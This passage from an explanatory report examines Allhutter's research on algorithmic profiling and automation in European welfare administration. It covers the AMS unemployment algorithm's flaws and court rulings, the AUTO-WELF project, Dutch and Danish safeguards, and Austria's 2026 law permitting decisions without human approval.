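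Another reason for caution is that the authors describe their coefficients as base-10 logarithms, whereas the standard logistic formula needs natural logarithms. If they entered the numbers without converting them, all the scores moved towards 50%, and the 66% threshold worked like one of about 82%. That would help explain why so few people reached group A, and it could have changed the measured gap between women and men. It would not affect how well the model ranked people, which was only modestly well. Given one person who found work and one who didn't, the model ranked the one who found work higher about 65% of the time.

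The coefficient for women in this model was positive, at +0.20, contrary to what the public debate would have suggested. Young women in the sample were nine percentage points more likely than young men to find work, but the model exaggerated the difference. The published measures imply that it put roughly one in five women in group A and only about one in 50 men. Among people who did not find work, women were 19 percentage points more likely than men to be wrongly placed in group A and so miss out on support.

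This supports Allhutter's warning that errors would fall unequally on different groups. But the study couldn't examine group C, so it couldn't test the mechanism she and her colleagues stressed most, in which disadvantaged people get low scores and end up in that group. Achterhold and colleagues were more hopeful about technical fixes than Allhutter's team. One correction reduced the gap in mistaken group A placements from 19 points to four and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 64%. They called such methods necessary but not sufficient, because a corrected model still doesn't settle who should get help.

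### Five years in court

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority said that no law specifically allowed the AMS to profile people in this way, and that the system made automated decisions of the kind restricted by Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That article protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, and the authority appealed.

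The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, agreed with the AMS on the first point, finding that existing law described the employment service's task and the data it could use clearly enough, even for health data. On the second point, it relied on a judgment the EU's Court of Justice had issued two weeks earlier about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Under that judgment, a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it decisively. Giving advisers the formal final say was therefore not enough to make the system lawful, and the lower court had to determine how much the score influenced their decisions.

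The 2023 judgment corrected one of the team's legal claims. Allhutter and colleagues had written that the AMS could avoid the GDPR's limits on automated decisions by calling the system a "second opinion", but after the judgment that label alone was not enough.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers had to interview each person before assessing them and were trained in what the model left out. They could change the result, and the software couldn't reverse their changes. The AMS also monitored how often advisers made corrections, so that it could step in if they were accepting scores routinely. The court saw no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive.

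The ruling counts against the team's fear of rubber-stamping, but not conclusively. The court was judging the AMS's rules, training and controls for a system that had never been in compulsory nationwide use. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court allowed no ordinary appeal, but an extraordinary one was still possible.

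Together, the 2023 and 2025 judgments answer the authority's objections under data protection law. They don't establish that the predictions were accurate, that errors fell equally on women and men, or that people with poor prospects should get less training. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that Kopf, by then head of the AMS, said the ruling confirmed that the AMS had acted lawfully and complained of public prejudgment.

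Despite the court victory, Kopf ruled out reviving the system. He said the ban had also covered storing the data, so the AMS had deleted everything in autumn 2020, before its first win in court, and lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million. He added that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

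## What has she found and recommended about AI in the welfare state and public administration?

While the AMS case was still in the courts, Allhutter moved on from the single algorithm to what such systems depend on, which she calls infrastructure. This includes the registers that supply the data, the firms that sell the software, the officials who work with the results and the laws on what a machine may decide.

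A case from her 2026 report for the Austrian parliament shows how examining only the software can miss the cause of a problem. When Austria paid its residents a "climate bonus" to offset the carbon price, the Interior Ministry's records of residence permits turned out to be incomplete, and many people complained. The fault lay in the record-keeping of district authorities. Allhutter and colleagues add that local authorities often have nobody whose main job is to look after data.

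### AUTO-WELF

AUTO-WELF ("Automating Welfare") ran from November 2022 to December 2025. The FWF paid €306,074 for the Austrian part, which Allhutter led. Her main partners were Anne Kaun at Södertörn University in Sweden, Stine Lomborg in Copenhagen, Christian Pentzold in Leipzig and Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska at the Polish Academy of Sciences. Sztandar-Sztanderska had earlier studied Poland's system for profiling the unemployed. Researchers in Tallinn, Bologna and Lisbon also took part.

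The teams compared eight countries in pairs, each representing a type of welfare state: Austria and Germany, Italy and Portugal, Estonia and Poland, Denmark and Sweden. Software is built around each type's rules about who is entitled to what. Austria ties benefits closely to paid work, and partners who stay at home to care for others often have only entitlements derived from the earner's, as Allhutter told scilog, the FWF's science magazine, in May 2024. A system that relies on employment records would hold far more data on the earner than on the partner at home.

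In each country the researchers chose two systems, one from a core service such as health or employment and one from local government. They observed how authorities introduced the systems, and they held workshops with caseworkers and the people affected. Allhutter's team also interviewed developers, decision-makers and caseworkers in Austrian institutions. Judging by the talks ITA lists, she and Mager concentrated on public health insurance and open government data.

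Two articles set out the project's ideas. The first, from 2023, proposed studying automated welfare with the "capabilities approach", which judges a policy by what it enables people to do and be. Allhutter was first author of the second, *Public value in the making of automated and datafied welfare futures* (2024). In public management, "public value" means what a service contributes to society rather than what it saves. In March 2025 she turned the article into a two-page dossier for policymakers. She argued that automation brings a technical logic into welfare offices and that the consequences for social policy are neglected. According to ITA's *When algorithms decide on social welfare* (2025), she wants authorities, before they adopt the latest technology, to explain on what basis they assess people.

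One of her examples is a careers chatbot introduced by the AMS, which tended to suggest hairdressing or fashion retail to women and IT to men because its training data was full of these stereotypes. The AMS had to have it revised. The case supports her point that systems can reproduce inequality without anyone intending it, but it also shows that an authority can act on a fault once it is noticed. She also gave favourable examples. Simple rule-based software can check whether an application form is complete, and a "digital twin", a computer model of a city, can show which areas have worse air.

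The project published two sets of recommendations, developed with the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They don't name individual authors, so they reflect the consortium's position more than Allhutter's own. AUTO-WELF's *Curtail public dependencies of private tech* reports that private firms often supply the technology behind automated welfare, especially in the Nordic countries and less so in Austria and Germany, where data protection carries more weight. Authorities that rely on Microsoft or on Amazon's cloud find it hard to switch providers. Courts of audit, data protection agencies and equality bodies often lack the money or expertise to check the systems. The project recommends public investment in European alternatives, and citizen councils that review large technology purchases.

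The second brief, AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, covers the people who use the systems or are subject to them. Many caseworkers feel they are losing specialist knowledge while taking on more tasks. Claimants often don't know which systems are in use, and many of the most disadvantaged find digital self-service a burden. Caseworkers and claimants usually have no say in the design. The project recommends an "algorithm ombudsman" in each country and a public European register of welfare algorithms. The register would include simple systems that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover, which is sensible because they can also wrongly stop someone's benefit.

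Both briefs state their findings in general terms, without figures or named cases. Observation and interviews are good ways to learn how a caseworker's job changes, but they can't show how common the change is across eight countries.

### Mind scripting and welfare fraud

Allhutter also used mind scripting, her method of group work on written memories, to study welfare fraud detection. In June 2025 she and Mager presented it in Vienna as a technology assessment method that can expose the practices and values behind fraud detection. Her own July talk, "Memories of safeguarding the welfare state", dealt with people's "affective investments", or emotional stake, in catching fraud by algorithm.

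The subject suits the method because people who search for fraud may sincerely believe they are protecting the welfare state, and that belief can affect which errors seem acceptable. But ITA lists only the talks, and no publication of the memories or the group's analysis, so the work adds no evidence yet of the method's effects.

### Her public position on AI risk

In public, Allhutter mostly talks about harms that authorities can already cause. She is concerned about inequality, and told scilog that social relationships are too complex to model easily, so decisions based on data aren't necessarily fairer or more objective. She is also concerned about accountability, and wants a legal framework, regular audits and a right for citizens to know what systems do with their data. She has made this argument to the Austrian Court of Audit, in talks that the project's list of public activities dates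 to September 2023 and February 2024. The second was about whether the AMS algorithm served the AMS's own goals. She also sits on a UNESCO advisory board on AI ethics and worked with Michael Nentwich on EPTA's 2024 report on AI and democracy.

These concerns stem from Allhutter's objection to efficiency as the main aim. She argues that the shortage of money for welfare is partly a result of how society distributes its resources, and that a modern welfare state should use technology for "one thing above all: equity". An official could reply that speed is also a matter of fairness to someone waiting for a heating subsidy, and that automatic payments reach people who would never have applied. Allhutter agrees that rule-based systems can make procedures more efficient. The disagreement is over whether savings or equity should come first when the cheapest system treats some people worse.

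### The 2026 report to parliament

She had a chance to turn these views into advice in the parliamentary study, which she led with Nentwich. She wrote the report with Fischer, Habiger and Schönanger. The team surveyed public bodies online, interviewed nine experts and held two workshops. Twenty-five officials attended the first in November 2025, and members of parliament joined the second in April 2026.

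The survey produced 29 complete responses from 24 bodies: 12 of the 14 federal ministries, the parliamentary administration, five state-level bodies and six municipalities. It covered most ministries, but six municipalities provide little evidence about the more than 2,000 in Austria. The researchers asked officials and experts about citizens' needs but did not survey benefit recipients, which is a weakness given their aim of putting citizens at the centre.

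Almost all the bodies used generative AI, mostly as chatbots for staff or the public. Some seemed to have no clear goal for it. Often nobody evaluated the results, or the contractor that built the system did, which is a conflict of interest. One practical reason officials gave for providing their own tools was to stop staff from putting confidential material into private AI accounts. Allhutter and colleagues thought this sensible but warned that it also reinforces the idea that using AI is inevitable.

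They were sceptical about promised savings but found clear gains in narrow, repetitive jobs. In one, software approves straightforward travel receipts and leaves only the doubtful ones to a person. The evidence they cite for their scepticism includes a 2025 experiment in which programmers felt faster with AI but took longer. Coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the experiment is now better evidence that people misjudge their own productivity than that AI slows them down.

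The part on algorithmic decision support shows that Austrian authorities already partly automate decisions on social benefits, heating subsidies, student travel passes and asylum procedures. In some cases a person checks every decision, in others only a sample or only the input data. The Finance Ministry's predictive analysis unit has helped recover additional tax. The AMS, which gave up its profiling system, told the researchers in May 2026 that it was considering pattern recognition to detect benefit abuse.

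The authors distinguish rule-based programs from machine-learning systems. A rule-based program applies fixed conditions, such as "pay the allowance if the child is registered and under 18", and an official can trace exactly why it reached a result. The authors consider such programs suitable even for full automation. A machine-learning system derives its own patterns from past cases, and these are much harder to explain or dispute. The authors therefore regret that public authorities make little use of older, traceable techniques such as ontologies, the formal data models that Allhutter had studied years before. Traceable rules can still use unfair categories, but a claimant can find the rule and object to it.

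### Lessons from the Netherlands and Denmark

The Netherlands has both the worst failures in the parliamentary report and some of the best safeguards. Between 2012 and 2019, about 30,000 people lost payments because of a system that looked for fraud in childcare benefits. Some had to repay large sums, and some parents lost custody of their children. Dual nationality was one of the system's risk factors. The report places the scandal in the city of Amsterdam, but the national tax authority was responsible. The scilog article attributes the scandal to SyRI, a separate system for linking data from several authorities. A court stopped SyRI in 2020 because it violated fundamental rights.

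Amsterdam's own experiment is more instructive because the city tried hard to get it right. It set out to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud, consulted benefit recipients and experts, and followed published guidelines on responsible AI. The first version flagged too many men without Dutch citizenship. After the developers corrected this, a new version flagged too many women with Dutch citizenship. The model also performed no better than caseworkers, and the city ended the project in 2023. This strongly supports Allhutter's doubts about purely technical corrections, although one project doesn't prove that every such model must fail. It also shows the value of being able to stop a project, which the city had allowed for from the start.

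Dutch authorities now use several checks. In a fundamental rights assessment called FRAIA, a mixed team works through questions about an algorithm's purpose, the rights it could violate and whether the risk is proportionate. Another, DEDA, covers wider problems such as "function creep", the gradual use of a system for purposes nobody originally approved. Since 2023 the Finance Ministry has also had an independent commission on data analysis, and it must follow the commission's advice or give reasons for not doing so ("comply or explain").

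One of the commission's cases concerns a Dutch tax authority system that uses logistic regression, the same kind of model as the AMS's published example. It uses data such as income, debt and missed tax returns to find people heading for tax trouble and offer them help early. Despite this aim, the commission was concerned that an uninvited offer can be patronising and a wrong score can stigmatise someone. It told the authority to show which groups its errors affect, explain how people can contest a result, and look for other ways to reach the same goal. Comparing the case with the AMS algorithm supports Allhutter's view that the purpose of a score matters as much as the mathematics.

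Denmark is the report's example of independent research. Its National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society, which two ministries fund, studies how AI affects both citizens and public employees. A 2026 research review by Allhutter's AUTO-WELF partner Lomborg and colleagues found that chatbots ease some tasks and create others. Staff have to maintain the chatbots and still deal with people who ring or write because a chatbot couldn't help them. Some citizens benefit from getting answers at any hour, but vulnerable people with complicated problems may find a chatbot one more obstacle.

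### Control over the state's own systems

Digital sovereignty here means the state's ability to control its own data and systems. Microsoft's office software dominates in Austrian authorities, and the exchange through which they share register data also runs on an American company's product. AUTO-WELF's finding that Austria depends less on private firms may therefore hold for welfare systems, but not for the everyday software around them. The Austrian army has begun moving to LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft's office software, after several years of staff training.

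Authorities have been more careful with generative AI from the start. They mostly use open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers without sending data to a supplier. Allhutter and colleagues call this only partial control, because large firms still train most of these models and so shape their political and cultural leanings. Even Apertus, a Swiss model built to be open, was trained partly on text that commercial models had generated. Using a local supplier doesn't guarantee security either. In 2025, intruders easily accessed customer data at an Innsbruck AI firm that advertised data sovereignty.

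The authors recommend that the state list its dependencies, rank them by risk and replace the most dangerous first. It should also have more than one possible supplier for each need. They admit that local development may cost more at first, but expect some of the money to return through jobs, skills and taxes. They don't estimate how much, so parliament can't tell from the report whether the change would pay for itself.

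### The options and the law of September 2026

The report ends with 26 options for parliament and the administration. Besides sovereignty, they cover public employees, citizens, evaluation, and cooperation between authorities. Several are familiar from Allhutter's earlier work, including stronger links to civil society and training officials to supervise a system effectively. Others, drawn from the foreign examples, include setting up an independent advisory commission and giving citizens fuller access to records of how the state uses their data, as Estonia already does.

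As the authors were finishing their work, the government was consulting on a bill to let authorities issue written decisions without any human approval. The draft required an authority to keep "determining influence" over the process. The authors questioned what this could mean for machine learning, where developers shape the outcome through their choice of training data, model settings and goals.

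The National Council, parliament's main chamber, passed the law on 23 September 2026 with the votes of the three governing parties. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, the law allows both rule-based systems and AI, and each decision must carry a notice that no human made it. Recipients have two weeks to object and don't have to give reasons. If they do object, the decision lapses and a person has to make a new one. Recipients of automated penalty notices can't object this way.

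| Option in the June report | What the September law provides |
|---|---|
| Effective human supervision | Ability to stop a case and pass it to a person; regular checks, normally on samples |
| Systematic impact assessment | A documented test phase, run by the authority or one above it |
| Transparency for citizens | A notice on each decision; a public list of the types of case decided automatically |
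| Independent advisory commission | None among the conditions Cornelißen lists |

The government's main argument is procedural efficiency. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, gave the examples of fee notices and general subsidies, which could be processed much faster in large numbers. The law also allows decisions without an application when the authority already has all the data, as Austria does with family allowance. The argument is a serious one because many officials are about to retire and budgets are tight, and for simple rules it is largely consistent with the report.

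However, the law allows automation well beyond simple rules. Germany permits full automation only where an official has no discretion, but Austria sets no such limit and doesn't distinguish ordinary automation from generative AI. According to the explanatory notes, self-learning systems will normally have to be ruled out, but the law itself doesn't exclude them. It also lets a chatbot take over an authority's legal duty to guide applicants, and the Danish review found that vulnerable people could lose out from this kind of use.

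The right to object is a useful protection because claimants don't have to understand the algorithm to get a human decision. But it helps only people who notice a mistake and act within two weeks. In the AMS case, the courts had to consider whether an adviser really made the decision. Under the new law, a human may not be involved until after the decision, and then only if the recipient objects. If the registers have as many gaps as they did for the climate bonus, mistakes could mainly affect immigrants, some of whom will find an official letter hard to challenge.

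The EU AI Act's further duties for high-risk systems, which can include AI that decides on essential benefits, apply only from December 2027. Until then, much depends on the ministries, which decide by regulation what types of case to automate. Without waiting for parliament to change the law, a ministry could follow the report's recommendations and set up an independent commission or require a rights assessment before it issues such a regulation.
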